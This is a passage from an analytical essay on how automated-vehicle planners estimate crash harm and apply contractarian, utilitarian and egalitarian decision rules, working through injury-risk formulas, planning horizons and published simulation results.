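Geisslinger and colleagues drop the constant and estimate the probability of injury directly, with a logistic function:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

H is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury. It rises slowly at low speeds, steeply in the middle and slowly again as it approaches 1. The coefficient c₁ sets how fast the risk grows with delta-v, and c_area adjusts it for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the function to the Crash Report Sampling System, a database run by the US road safety agency NHTSA, but do not print the coefficients. They ran one regression for protected road users, such as people in cars and lorries, and another for unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

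Li and Okhrin use this function in EthicAR, with the same expression for delta-v:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

Here α is the angle between the two directions of travel. By the law of cosines, the square root is the size of the difference between the two velocities, which is the closing speed again. For two cars at 10 m/s each, it is 20 m/s head-on, 14.1 m/s at right angles and zero in the same direction. So, apart from the special rule for pedestrians, EthicAR and the 2020 planner calculate the same delta-v but differ in how they convert it into harm.

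Li and Okhrin give one set of coefficients: c₀ is 4.457, c₁ is 0.177, and c_area is 0.244 for a side impact and −0.431 for a rear impact. They vary the coefficients by area of impact but not by type of road user, and do not say whether pedestrians get a different set. The calculations below use these values, with delta-v in metres per second and c_area set to zero for a frontal impact.

Suppose the 2,185 kg automated vehicle, travelling at 50 km/h, hits either an 80 kg pedestrian who is standing still or the front of the stationary small car. The pedestrian's delta-v is 13.4 m/s, which gives an 11% risk of serious injury. The small car's is 9.1 m/s, which gives its driver a 5.5% risk. The pedestrian's risk is twice as high only because the pedestrian weighs less than a car. At the same delta-v, these coefficients would give both people the same risk, even though the pedestrian has no crumple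 zone. Geisslinger and colleagues' separate regression for unprotected road users is meant to correct this. In their simulations, vulnerable road users still carried more risk than others, which the researchers attribute to the greater harm these people suffer in a crash.

### Straight line or curve

With a fixed constant, the 2020 formula makes harm proportional to delta-v, so doubling the change in velocity always doubles the harm. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the linear form is a simplification. They would have preferred a regression on crash data, but open databases do not record the velocities at impact. The table compares the linear formula with EthicAR's curve for frontal impacts.

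| Delta-v | Linear harm, c = 1 | Logistic risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 | 1.1% |
| 5 m/s | 5 | 2.7% |
| 10 m/s | 10 | 6.4% |
| 20 m/s | 20 | 29% |
| 40 m/s | 40 | 93% |

As delta-v rises from 10 to 20 m/s, linear harm doubles, while the logistic risk rises about four and a half times. The difference matters when a planner adds up harms across people. On the linear scale, one person with a delta-v of 20 m/s is as bad as two people with 10 m/s each. The logistic curve gives 0.29 expected serious injuries for the one person and 0.13 for the two people combined.

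The shape of the harm function also affects expected harm. With linear harm, a one-in-ten chance of a 20 m/s change in velocity has the same expected harm as a certain 2 m/s bump. Most people would take the bump. Under the curve, the bump is also the better choice, with a risk of 1.6% compared with 2.9% for the gamble.

The linear form probably caused little error in the 2020 simulation, where speeds were low and most of the delta-vs were between about 3 and 7 m/s. Over that range, linear harm increases by a factor of 2.3 and the logistic risk by a factor of 2.0. The error would be larger in a planner for faster roads, and de Moura and colleagues list higher speeds as future work.

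The logistic curve has its own weakness at low speeds, because it never reaches zero. It gives a 1.1% risk of serious injury for a collision in which nobody's velocity changes. At 3 m/s, more than half of the estimated risk comes from this minimum. The curve also gives the people in the automated vehicle a 1.2% risk when their car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h, and nearly all of that comes from the minimum. The 2020 formula's value of zero is probably closer to the truth, as long as the car hits nothing else.

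### How far the injury data disagree

The occupant thresholds in the companion paper and the regression behind EthicAR both go back to American data from NHTSA. They should roughly agree, but they don't. The table shows the delta-v at which the risk of a MAIS3+ injury reaches 10%. (The EthicAR figures come from solving its function for H = 0.1.)

| Impact on the occupant's car | Evans and colleagues | EthicAR's function |
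|---|---|---|
| Front | 28 km/h | 46 km/h |
| Side | 20 km/h (driver's side), 23 km/h (passenger's side) | 41 km/h |
| Rear | 38 km/h | 55 km/h |

In both columns, side impacts are the most dangerous and rear impacts the least. But EthicAR's function reaches the same risk only at a change in velocity 1.4 to 2 times as large. For a frontal impact at 28 km/h, the companion paper's threshold implies a 10% risk and EthicAR's function gives 4.4%. The two may be based on different samples of crashes or on different ways of estimating the change in velocity. Neither planner's harm figures include a margin of error, although the 2020 planner may have to choose between actions with expected harms as close as 3.64 and 3.61.

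Some of the disagreement may come from how Δv is defined. Evans and colleagues define it as the difference between the two road users' velocities, and they compare their thresholds with the closing speed. Crash researchers more often use the term for the change in one vehicle's velocity during the crash. If the thresholds refer to that change, the automated vehicle's occupants would reach 28 km/h in a head-on crash with the small car only at a closing speed of about 81 km/h, and the planner would be classifying their collision as severe at roughly a third of the right speed.

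Evans and colleagues list other problems with the data. The data come from a small number of countries, many crashes go unreported, investigators have to estimate speeds, and assessors differ in how they assign AIS grades. Public databases often lack the direction of impact and the type of vehicle, although the table shows how much direction matters. Vehicle type also matters, since an SUV protects its own occupants well but does more damage to other cars. With a constant of 1, the momentum formula accounts for the SUV's weight but not its stiffness or bonnet height.

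### Whose injury the figure describes

The occupant thresholds in the companion paper describe belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55 in crashes without a rollover. A planner that uses them applies the same figures to a child in the back, an unbelted passenger and an 80-year-old driver. Age matters for pedestrians too, so a pedestrian curve depends on the ages of the people in the study.

Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age and gender to comply with ethics committees and the law in many countries. Evans and colleagues report that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender or physical constitution. The obvious target of such a rule is planners that assign more value to some lives than others. But Evans and colleagues also note that an older person is more likely to be hurt or killed in a given collision, which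 could strengthen that person's claim to safety without any judgement about the value of a life.

Leaving age out therefore disadvantages older people, because the planner underestimates how badly a collision would hurt them. Using more personal information also has drawbacks. Evans and colleagues repeat Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A planner that detects helmets and minimises harm will hit the rider who is wearing one. The harm estimate is more accurate, but using it this way gives motorcyclists a reason not to wear helmets. The same objection would apply to seat belts if a planner could detect them.

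The hardest assumption to defend is that the number of passengers plays no part in the decision. De Moura and colleagues state this and give each vehicle a single harm figure, so a car with four people in it counts as one road user, just as a car with only a driver does.

A full car actually gets a slightly lower harm figure than the same car with one occupant, because Evans and colleagues include the passengers' mass in the mass of the vehicle, and a heavier car has a smaller delta-v. If the small car carries four people of 80 kg instead of one, its share of the closing speed in a crash with the 2,185 kg automated vehicle falls from 66% to 61%. The planner's estimate of the harm falls by about 7%, even though three more people are in danger. Counting each occupant separately would make the estimate 3.7 times the figure for one occupant.

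A planner often cannot detect how many people are in another car, so some simplification is unavoidable. It could assume an average number of occupants, although that would put lone pedestrians at a disadvantage. Simplifying is harder to justify for the car's own passengers, since a car can easily detect which of its seats are taken.

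## When the planner starts counting harm, and how far ahead it sees

The harm figures in the 2020 planner have no effect on most journeys, because de Moura and colleagues use them "when, and only when" the planner detects a dilemma situation. How often the planner counts harm therefore depends on how it determines that no safe action remains, and that depends heavily on how far ahead it calculates.

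### Building the tree of futures

The planner has no ready-made list of states. It starts from the car's present position and calculates where each of the 15 actions would take it, using a simple model of a front-wheel-drive vehicle:

ẋ = v · cos θ · cos φ,  ẏ = v · sin θ · cos φ,  θ̇ = (v / l) · sin φ

The dots mean rates of change. The car has position (x, y), direction θ, speed v, steering angle φ and wheelbase l, which is 2.933 m here. The model assumes that the tyres never slip.

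Each action lasts half a second. The planner tries all 15 actions from every state it reaches, so after four steps, or two seconds, the tree has up to 15⁴ = 50,625 end points. The uncertain steering adds no branches, because if the car turns less sharply than intended, it ends up where the neighbouring action would have taken it.

The predicted positions of other road users are the same in every branch. A pedestrian keeps walking at the same pace whether the car brakes or accelerates towards her, and an oncoming driver never slows down to let the car back into its lane. Real drivers often slow down, so some of the crashes in the tree would not happen on a road.

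### When every action ends in a crash

De Moura and colleagues do not say what it means for every action to "cause" an accident when the steering is random. Suppose the only way past an obstacle is to steer hard left, which works with probability 0.9 and otherwise puts the car in front of an oncoming vehicle. If any chance of a crash counts, the car has no safe action and the harm rule takes over. The ordinary reward decides if only the intended result counts, because steering left is then a safe action. This second interpretation fits the idea of an unavoidable accident better, but it means ignoring who would get hurt in a crash with a one-in-ten chance of happening.

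An action can also avoid a crash now but make one certain half a second later. De Moura and colleagues therefore project future collisions back into earlier states. Suppose every action in state B ends in a crash, and the only crash-free action in the earlier state A leads to B. A planner that looked only one step ahead would treat that action as safe. With the projection, the planner marks A as a dilemma situation too and passes the harm information from B back to A. It repeats this until it reaches the present state. The planner can then apply the harm rule earlier, while the car still has some room to maneuver.

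They also don't specify whether one route into a dilemma situation is enough to mark the state before it. The method makes sense only if marking a state requires every crash-free action from it to lead to a dilemma. Otherwise, a single bad action would trigger the harm rule while the car still had good alternatives.

The planner counts harm only when all 15 actions lead to a crash. If even one avoids a crash, whether the other 14 would hit a wall or a pedestrian does not affect the planner's choice. The projection passes back only crashes that are in the tree, so a crash 2.1 seconds away has no influence on a two-second plan.

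### What half a second changes

De Moura and colleagues first ran the planner in Webots, a robot simulator, without forcing a dilemma, since they think the car should not create accidents or critical situations on its own. Two pedestrians, 2.5 metres apart, step into the road about 20 metres ahead of the car's starting point and walk at 1 m/s. A vehicle approaches in the opposite lane at 10 m/s, starting from the 100, 80 or 40 metre mark. The car plans two seconds ahead, drives for one second and plans again.

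| Pedestrians | Oncoming vehicle starts at | Four transitions (2 s) | Five transitions (2.5 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cross straight | 100 m | Goes round them and returns to its lane | Not reported |
| Both cross straight | 80 m | Hits the wall beyond the sidewalk | Finds a viable path |
| Both cross straight | 40 m | Slows down and keeps rolling until the way is clear | Much the same |
| One crosses diagonally | 40 m | Stays off the sidewalk and crashes | Accelerates onto the sidewalk and avoids the crash |

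In the 80-metre run, the car pulled out to go round the pedestrians before its plan covered the return to its own lane. A rough calculation shows why a two-second plan was too short. The car is 4.85 metres long, so it has to travel more than 7 metres to get past two people standing 2.5 metres apart. At 4 m/s, about its speed in the later dilemma runs, that takes 1.8 seconds, leaving almost no time to pull out and move back in.

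With five transitions, the car turned back towards its lane sooner and nobody was hurt. The road, the pedestrians and the oncoming vehicle were the same in both runs, so the planning method caused the unavoidable collision in the first run. A harm rule applied once the collision was unavoidable would have determined who was hurt by the planner's mistake.

The extra half second raised total calculation time from 60.1 to 802.4 seconds, a roughly 13-fold increase that is close to the 15-fold growth of the tree. If calculation time kept growing at that rate, planning six transitions ahead would take about three hours, and planning eight transitions (four seconds) ahead would take about three weeks.

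Four seconds matters because this car needs that long to stop from 4 m/s. The actions that de Moura and colleagues list for their dilemma runs change its speed at only 1 m/s², so it travels 8 metres before stopping. Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, treat 2 m/s² as comfortable braking and 9 m/s² as the most that the tyres can deliver. At 9 m/s², the car would stop in less than half a second and less than a metre.

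The planner therefore has no emergency stop among its actions, and even its gentle stop takes twice as long as its normal plan. This makes dilemmas more common than they would be for a real car. Emergency braking might have saved the pedestrian in the forced-dilemma run, although the oncoming vehicle could still have hit a stationary car in its lane. Judging a harm rule by the action it selects takes for granted the list of available actions, which the designer also wrote.

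De Moura and colleagues found that a single left turn could create a dilemma situation when the car went too fast, because every action lasts the same time at any speed. With the wheels turned 20 degrees, half a second changes the car's direction by about 13 degrees at 4 m/s and about 33 degrees at 10 m/s. A real car would skid in the faster turn. A planner with only a few coarse actions can miss a gentle turn that would have been safe.

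De Moura and colleagues propose several remedies. The length of an action could vary with speed, and each plan could run to the end of a manoeuvre, so that the car always starts and finishes in a low-risk state. The planner could also examine only the most probable next states, as some POMDP solvers do, instead of building the whole tree.

### Slowing down for someone who may not be there

A POMDP planner can slow the car because a pedestrian might be behind a lorry, even if it has not detected anyone. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it with every new observation. The 2020 planner can slow down for a pedestrian only once the prediction places her on the road.

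Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, built a planner for a car that has to go round a large parked vehicle hiding part of a crosswalk. The state consists of the car's speed, its distance along a 60-metre path and whether a pedestrian is crossing. The planner observes how much of the road the laser scanner cannot cover and whether a separate detector has found a pedestrian. It then picks a percentage of the desired speed, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

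With speed in steps of 1 m/s and distance in steps of half a metre, the model has only about 2,600 states. Thornton could therefore compute a policy for the whole path in advance, instead of for the next two seconds. This is possible because a separate controller handles the steering.

The reward has three parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car reaches the end of the path | +100 |
| The car fails to yield to a crossing pedestrian | −50 |
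| The car exceeds 6 m/s without being able to see whether anyone is crossing | −5 |

Thornton describes the last penalty as orders of magnitude below the collision cost but does not list that cost. The planner does not estimate injury, and the penalty for failing to yield is the same at 2 m/s as at 6 m/s.

In simulation, Thornton compared the planner with a simple rule that slows the car in proportion to how much of the road is hidden. When a pedestrian was hidden behind a parked vehicle, the car using the simple rule slowed, sped up again and narrowly missed her. The POMDP car endangered nobody, but it slowed to about 2 m/s and crept up behind the parked vehicle until it was too close to get round and became stuck. When the pedestrian was in plain view, both cars stopped at the crosswalk, though the POMDP car barely made it round the parked vehicle.

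Thornton attributes the car getting stuck to another short horizon. The steering controller looks a fixed time ahead, so at 2 m/s its horizon covers too little road to find a way round.

The solution method, QMDP, may also have contributed. It assumes that all uncertainty will disappear at the next step. Suppose the planner assigns a 50% probability to someone crossing. Moving now has an expected penalty of 25. Waiting one step only delays the final reward of 100, which reduces its value by at most 5 points with a discount factor of, say, 0.95. Waiting scores better because QMDP assumes that the planner will know at the next step whether anyone is crossing. But the parked vehicle is still in the way at that step, and unless the estimated probability of someone crossing has fallen a lot, the same calculation favours waiting again. Because QMDP assumes the uncertainty will disappear anyway,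 it also places no value on edging forward to get a better view, which is what a human driver would do.

Thornton, Lewis and colleagues tested a POMDP speed controller for a hidden crosswalk on a real vehicle on a closed course, as reported in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2018). Value sensitive design is a method for turning human values, here safety, legality and mobility, into engineering specifications. Thornton's dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), describes two rounds of this process for a crosswalk.

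Kapania and colleagues rebuilt the dissertation's planner and give its reward as the sum of four terms:

r = g_legality + g_safety + g_efficient + g_smooth

The first two encourage the car to stop when a pedestrian is in the crosswalk, the third rewards speed when nobody is there, and the fourth discourages abrupt changes in acceleration. They compared it with their own controller, which switches between four rules: drive normally, yield, brake hard or speed up. They tested each method on 750 simulated crossings with a speed limit of 4.5 m/s. Pedestrians stepped out when the car was, on average, four seconds away.

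Kapania and colleagues report that the POMDP planner and the rule-based controller both kept a safe distance in every crossing. The planner braked more gently when the pedestrian left a gap of five or six seconds, but it also slowed for pedestrians who were waiting for the car to pass, because they might step out at the last moment. The rule-based controller kept its speed in those cases, and if someone stepped out too late for it to stop, it accelerated through the crosswalk.

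Kapania and colleagues treat the POMDP planner's extra slowing as a loss of efficiency, but it also keeps the car out of situations where braking no longer works. Their own car passed at least 2 metres from the pedestrian even in the riskiest case, but the simulated pedestrians walked at a constant 1.2 m/s. Someone who started running, perhaps because a car was accelerating towards the crosswalk, could close that gap.

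De Moura and colleagues mention a 2019 system by Pusse and Klusch, who built car-pedestrian test scenes from real accidents in the German In-Depth Accident Study and trained a combination of POMDP planning and deep reinforcement learning to find collision-free paths through them. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* compares planners in simulations where a car must make three freeway lane changes in quick succession among drivers whose internal states it cannot observe. A full POMDP method did better than both an overconfident and a cautious MDP planner, and at least as well as QMDP.

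Researchers have continued to study hidden pedestrians, using POMDPs and other methods. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025) cites POMDP planners from 2019 and 2021, along with reinforcement learning and other control methods for the same problem.

These planners weaken the case for a special harm rule, because a car that anticipates trouble should need one less often. But they still have to trade delay against injury. Thornton's reward values of +100, −50 and −5 determine how much the car slows, every time it passes that crosswalk, for a pedestrian who may not be there.

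### Can a car always avoid the dilemma?

Some people in the industry think harm rules solve a problem that will not occur. David Twohig, who has worked for the robotaxi company Waymo, calls the trolley problem a myth in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* ("Self-driving cars will never choose who must live and die"), published by the French car site Caradisiac in 2026. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. Twohig thinks an automated car should never get into a situation where it cannot prevent the accident. Caradisiac adds a sceptical "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

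The simulations partly support him. The wall crash disappeared when the planner looked half a second further ahead, and de Moura and colleagues had to make the oncoming vehicle jump within a single time step to produce their main dilemma. Road deaths are also rare per mile. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, gives the 2024 American rate as 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles. Crashes where the driver could choose between victims must account for a small part of those deaths.

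But "should never" describes a design goal, and meeting it would require the car to drive slowly. Suppose the car is passing parked vans and someone could step out 2 metres ahead of it. Braking at 9 m/s² with no delay, it would have to stay below 6 m/s, or 22 km/h, to be sure of stopping. With the half-second brake delay that Kapania and colleagues allowed for in their test car, the limit falls to 3 m/s, or 11 km/h. A robotaxi service is unlikely to drive past every parked van that slowly. At any higher speed, there is some chance that a person will appear too close for the car to avoid, and Defant's list of incidents that make headlines includes a child who runs into the street and is struck.

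Automated cars also get into situations that their designers meant them to avoid. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, writes that Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide in May 2026 after they repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. Three then entered another closure on US 101, and in November California barred the company from every freeway in the state. Hatlestad writes for a climate campaign that opposes the expansion of robotaxis, and none of these incidents was a choice between victims. Still, they are a reason to doubt that designing a car to avoid a situation is enough to keep it from happening.

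Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, rejects the trolley problem on different grounds, arguing that once people understand the mathematics of these vehicles, starting with the POMDP, they will see that other design choices matter far more morally. This is a better objection than Twohig's because it does not depend on dilemmas being impossible. It also leaves the designer with many ethical decisions to make.

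Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) studied one such choice in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. They interviewed 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, about a car stuck behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, the opposite lane is empty for now, and the passenger has an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rule. In an MDP planner, the designer has to settle this trade-off by setting weights for lost time, lane position and closeness to the cyclist, and those weights then apply to every car that runs the software.

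Harm to animals and damage to property raise similar questions. In AIhub's *Designing value aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a car must either injure a dog or accept material damage, for example by hitting a roadside barrier. The researchers note that current systems are not designed to handle such conflicts explicitly. The 2020 harm formula covers only injury to people, and hitting the barrier might hurt the passengers, so the formula would presumably favour hitting the dog.

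### Where to drive between two other road users

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, share Goodall's view that ordinary driving distributes risk, since giving one road user more space often leaves another with less. Braking does not avoid this trade-off, because the car still has to be somewhere on the road.

A survey tested what people in Germany want a self-driving car to do. Participants saw the car between two other road users and could place it in any of 99 positions from left to right. They were told that the overall chance of a collision was very small, was lowest in the middle, and rose exponentially as the car moved away from it. A collision would kill everyone involved, but the car could not hit both road users.

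Krügel and Uhl used 29 versions of the scene. They varied how many people were in the neighbouring cars, sometimes replaced the car on the right with a cyclist, and asked some participants to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car. Each participant judged one version.

A planner that gives every collision the same penalty would choose the middle position, but one that counts deaths would not. A simple model, which is not from the paper, shows why. Suppose the self-driving car is empty and drives between a car carrying five people and a car carrying one. In the middle position, it hits each car once in a million trips. Moving towards the car with one person multiplies the chance of hitting that car by some factor and divides the chance of hitting the other car by the same factor.

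| Position | Hits the car with five people | Hits the car with one person | All collisions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Fewest deaths | 0.45 | 2.24 | 2.68 | 4.47 |

*All figures are per million trips.*

Neither moving over nor keeping to the middle is neutral. Moving over causes 34% more collisions but 25% fewer deaths, and it more than doubles the risk to the person travelling alone, only because they have no passengers. Keeping to the middle treats the two cars equally but leads to more deaths.

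The participants chose something between the two. When both cars had one occupant, they put the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers differed, they placed it modestly closer to the car with fewer people, and more so as the imbalance grew. In Krügel and Uhl's regression for an empty self-driving car, each one-point increase in the ratio of passengers moved it by 2.33 positions, so going from one against one to five against one would move it by about nine of the 99 positions.

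The result was much the same when participants imagined being inside the car, with a shift of 2.03 positions instead of 2.33. They were willing to accept a higher chance of dying to protect a larger group. Krügel and Uhl contrast this with earlier research on certain-death dilemmas, in which people wanted to ride in cars that protected their passengers no matter what. They suggest that people are more altruistic when they would probably survive. That is plausible, but moving a picture of a car had no consequences for participants, and they might choose differently when buying a real car.

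Cyclists got slightly more room than someone alone in a car. The difference was not statistically significant with one person on each side (p = 0.088), but it was significant when the car on the left held four or five people. Every collision in the survey was fatal, so vulnerability cannot easily explain this difference. Krügel and Uhl suggest that cyclists may deserve the extra room because they impose less risk on others.

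The survey has some weaknesses. Only 1,807 of 4,104 people answered both control questions correctly, so more than half of an originally representative sample was lost. Participants were also more reluctant to leave the middle when the fuller car was on the right, and Krügel and Uhl think this may reflect the German rule that drivers must leave a gap between lanes for emergency vehicles. The remaining participants did seem to understand the task. In a follow-up, 50 of 57 people correctly picked the middle position as having the lowest accident risk.

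Krügel and Uhl propose training driving algorithms on the judgments of a representative sample to build consensus about acceptable risks. But a majority's preference does not show that the person driving alone has agreed to carry more risk. Krügel and Uhl's results are stronger evidence against the view of Evans and colleagues that a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety in regular driving. Evans and colleagues suggest lower speeds or longer following distances around cyclists, and somebody has to decide how much delay that extra safety is worth.

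## Three ways of combining harms and the manoeuvre each selects

Once the planner finds that every action ends in a collision, it no longer considers lost time or lane position. It has an expected harm for each road user under each action, and it needs a decision rule to choose an action from these figures. De Moura and colleagues wrote three such rules in 2020, one contractarian, one utilitarian and one egalitarian. They tested each in the same simulated emergency, and the car hit a pedestrian under all three.

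### The three formulas

Philosophers devised most moral theories for individual decisions or for whole societies, so de Moura and colleagues had to adapt them for a car with half a second to act. In the formulas below, hᵢ(a) is the expected harm to road user i under action a, and "argmin" means the action that gives the lowest value.

The contractarian rule has two steps:

a_eq = argminₐ σ(h(a))

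then minimise the largest hᵢ(a), subject to hⱼ(a) ≤ hⱼ(a_eq) for everyone else

Here σ is the standard deviation of the harms, which measures how far they spread around their average. The first step finds the action with the most equal harms. The second looks for a different action that lowers the largest harm without raising anyone else's.

The rule borrows from John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) sets out two principles for a just society. As Evans and colleagues quote them, each person is entitled to as much liberty as everyone else can also have, and inequalities must benefit everyone. De Moura and colleagues turn the first principle into a right not to be targeted or directly disadvantaged by the car's decision, and the second into a concern for whoever would be hurt most.

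The formula omits much of this. Rawls's first principle requires as much liberty as possible, equally shared, but the standard deviation measures only equality, so four equally severe injuries are as good a starting point as four equal bruises. It also doesn't show whether the car is targeting someone. The second step is stricter than a concern for the worst off would require. If the starting action gives two drivers harms of 8 and 7, and another action would give them 1 and 7.5, the second action has the lower maximum, but the rule rejects it because it raises the second driver's harm by 0.5. A plain maximin rule, which only minimises the largest harm, would accept it. De Moura and colleagues cite a 2017 algorithm by Derek Leben that applies maximin to automated vehicles.

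The utilitarian rule adds up the harms and selects the action with the smallest total:

argminₐ Σᵢ hᵢ(a)

The formula comes from John Stuart Mill's Greatest Happiness Principle, which holds that actions are right to the extent that they promote happiness and wrong to the extent that they produce unhappiness. De Moura and colleagues use only the second half and replace unhappiness with injury. Mill meant the happiness of everyone affected, but the planner doesn't count passengers, so the formula isn't fully utilitarian even about injuries.

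The egalitarian rule multiplies each person's harm by a measure of inequality before adding:

argminₐ Σᵢ varᵢ(a) · hᵢ(a)

Evans and colleagues sought a remedy because a utilitarian sum puts no limit on how unequal the harms can be, and in some situations the result looks almost like targeting one road user to save all the others. They trace their remedy to the philosopher John Broome and a view they call communal egalitarianism, on which a better distribution can raise the total good even if the amounts people receive don't increase.

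Broome's idea loses a lot when it is turned into a formula that multiplies by a measure of inequality. If everyone's harm is the same, that measure is zero and so is the whole score. A crash that injured all four road users equally would therefore get the best possible score, however bad the injuries were, and a crash that only bruised one person would score worse.

### The forced dilemma

The automated vehicle is travelling at 4 m/s in the opposite lane to get around two pedestrians who have stepped into the road. De Moura and colleagues then move the oncoming car directly in front of the vehicle in a single time step. The vehicle can hit the car, the pedestrians or the barriers along the far edge of the sidewalk.

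For each rule, the paper reports the expected harms for five or six of the 15 actions. The table below gives the selected action, which is the one with the lowest score, and one alternative. "Turn away" means steering at the maximum rate away from the oncoming car, which takes the vehicle back towards the pedestrians.

| Rule | Action | Automated vehicle | Pedestrian 1 | Other car | Pedestrian 2 | Score |
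|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractarian | Hold speed, turn away (selected) | 0.383 | 4.38 | 0.730 | 4.00 | 1.83 |
| Contractarian | Slow down, turn the other way | 3.49 | 0 | 6.76 | 0 | 2.81 |
| Utilitarian | Slow down, turn away (selected) | 0.364 | 3.90 | 0.694 | 0 | 4.96 |
| Utilitarian | Slow down, turn the other way | 3.55 | 0 | 6.81 | 0 | 10.36 |
| Egalitarian | Speed up, turn away (selected) | 0.431 | 4.91 | 0.824 | 4.60 | 46.05 |
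| Egalitarian | Hold speed, turn away | 0.385 | 4.69 | 0.735 | 0 | 50.00 |

The scores are not comparable between rules, because the contractarian score is a standard deviation, the utilitarian score is a sum of harms, and the egalitarian score is a weighted sum.

Under all three rules, the vehicle turns its wheel the same way at the same rate. The rules differ only in whether the vehicle holds its speed, slows down or speeds up. It hits a pedestrian at 4 m/s under the contractarian rule, 3.1 m/s under the utilitarian rule and 4.5 m/s under the egalitarian rule. The impact at 4.5 m/s carries about 2.1 times the kinetic energy of the one at 3.1 m/s.

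Under at least the contractarian and utilitarian rules, the vehicle plans again before the impact, so the impact speed also depends on a later decision. Under the utilitarian rule, the vehicle slows to 3.5 m/s, speeds up to 4 m/s to escape the other car, and hits the pedestrian at 3.1 m/s while following its next plan.

### Why the smallest total falls on a pedestrian

The utilitarian result follows almost entirely from setting every vulnerability constant to 1. In a crash between two cars, each car's harm is then its share of the closing speed u, and the shares add up to the whole:

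h_AV + h_other = m_other / (m_AV + m_other) · u + m_AV / (m_AV + m_other) · u = u

In a crash with a pedestrian, the formula gives the vehicle a harm of zero and the pedestrian a harm of u, so the total is again u, the closing speed. This total doesn't depend on the masses or on whether the person hit is on foot or in a car. The rule therefore selects the action with the lowest expected closing speed.

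The published figures fit this. When the vehicle slows down and turns away, the steering works with probability 0.9 and the vehicle hits pedestrian 1 at a closing speed of about 4.3 m/s. With probability 0.1 it turns less sharply and hits the other car at about 10.6 m/s. The expected closing speed is 0.9 × 4.33 + 0.1 × 10.58 = 4.96 m/s, which matches the published total. (The closing speeds come from dividing the published harms by these probabilities. De Moura and colleagues don't print them.)

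An oncoming car adds its own speed to the collision, while a pedestrian adds at most a walking pace. This version of the utilitarian rule will therefore nearly always select hitting the pedestrian over hitting the oncoming car. If the car were parked and the pedestrian standing still, the two collisions would tie at equal speeds.

Hitting a wall would also tie with hitting the pedestrian, since it gives the vehicle a harm equal to its own speed. At 4 m/s, a crash into the barrier with probability 1 would score 4, which is better than 4.96. The rule would therefore have selected an action that led to the barrier, but none of the listed actions seems to. The harms to the automated vehicle and the other car have the same ratio in every row, which suggests that all the harm to the automated vehicle comes from hitting the other car.

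Now suppose the pedestrian has a vulnerability constant c, while the constant for people in cars stays at 1. The total for slowing down and turning away becomes

0.364 + 0.694 + 3.90c = 1.058 + 3.90c

The total for slowing down and turning the other way stays at 10.36, because no pedestrian is hurt. The two totals are equal when c is about 2.4. Above that value, the utilitarian rule selects a collision with the other car.

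The same calculation works for the other two rules, using the harms published for each. These thresholds are not in the paper, and they cover only the listed actions. The last column gives the risk of serious injury that would produce that constant under the companion paper's equation, c = 1/(1 − P).

| Rule | Choice changes when c exceeds | Whom the vehicle is then expected to hit | Pedestrian's risk of serious injury at that c |
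|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 1.15 | Other car and pedestrian 1 | 13% |
| Contractarian | 1.5 | Other car | 32% |
| Utilitarian | 2.4 | Other car | 58% |

The egalitarian rule switches manoeuvre first because its score grows roughly with the cube of the harm, so a small increase in the pedestrians' harm raises the score a lot.

These thresholds all seem plausible as measures of relative vulnerability, since someone on foot could well be two or three times as easy to injure as a belted driver. But at these speeds the companion paper's equation stays close to 1, so it would not have produced such constants. Whether the vehicle hits a pedestrian or another car in this simulation therefore depends more on how the designer defines vulnerability than on which of the three moral theories the designer prefers.

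Counting passengers would not have saved the pedestrian, because extra people in either car would increase the calculated harm of a crash between the cars without changing the calculated harm to the pedestrian.

### An action that is worse for everyone

A more basic problem with the egalitarian rule is that it selects speeding up over holding speed (46.05 against 50.00), even though speeding up raises the expected harm to everyone. It rises from 0.385 to 0.431 for the automated vehicle, from 4.69 to 4.91 for pedestrian 1, from 0.735 to 0.824 for the other car and from 0 to 4.60 for pedestrian 2.

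The scores depend on what "variance" means in the formula. Variance is usually the average squared distance from the mean, a single number for the whole group. With that definition, holding speed would score about 20.7 and speeding up about 46.2, so the rule would select holding speed. The formula gives the published scores only if each road user's "variance" is that person's own squared distance from the mean harm, which reproduces all five scores to within 0.3. This reading also fits the 2023 chapter, where Evans and colleagues suggest each person's absolute distance from the mean as an alternative.

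The next table splits the two scores into their parts.

| | Hold speed | Speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 1.45 | 2.69 |
| Pedestrian 1's distance from the mean | 3.24 | 2.22 |
| Pedestrian 1's part of the score | 49.16 | 24.17 |
| Pedestrian 2's part of the score | 0 | 16.76 |
| Both vehicles' part of the score | 0.82 | 5.07 |
| Total (published) | 49.98 (50.00) | 46.00 (46.05) |

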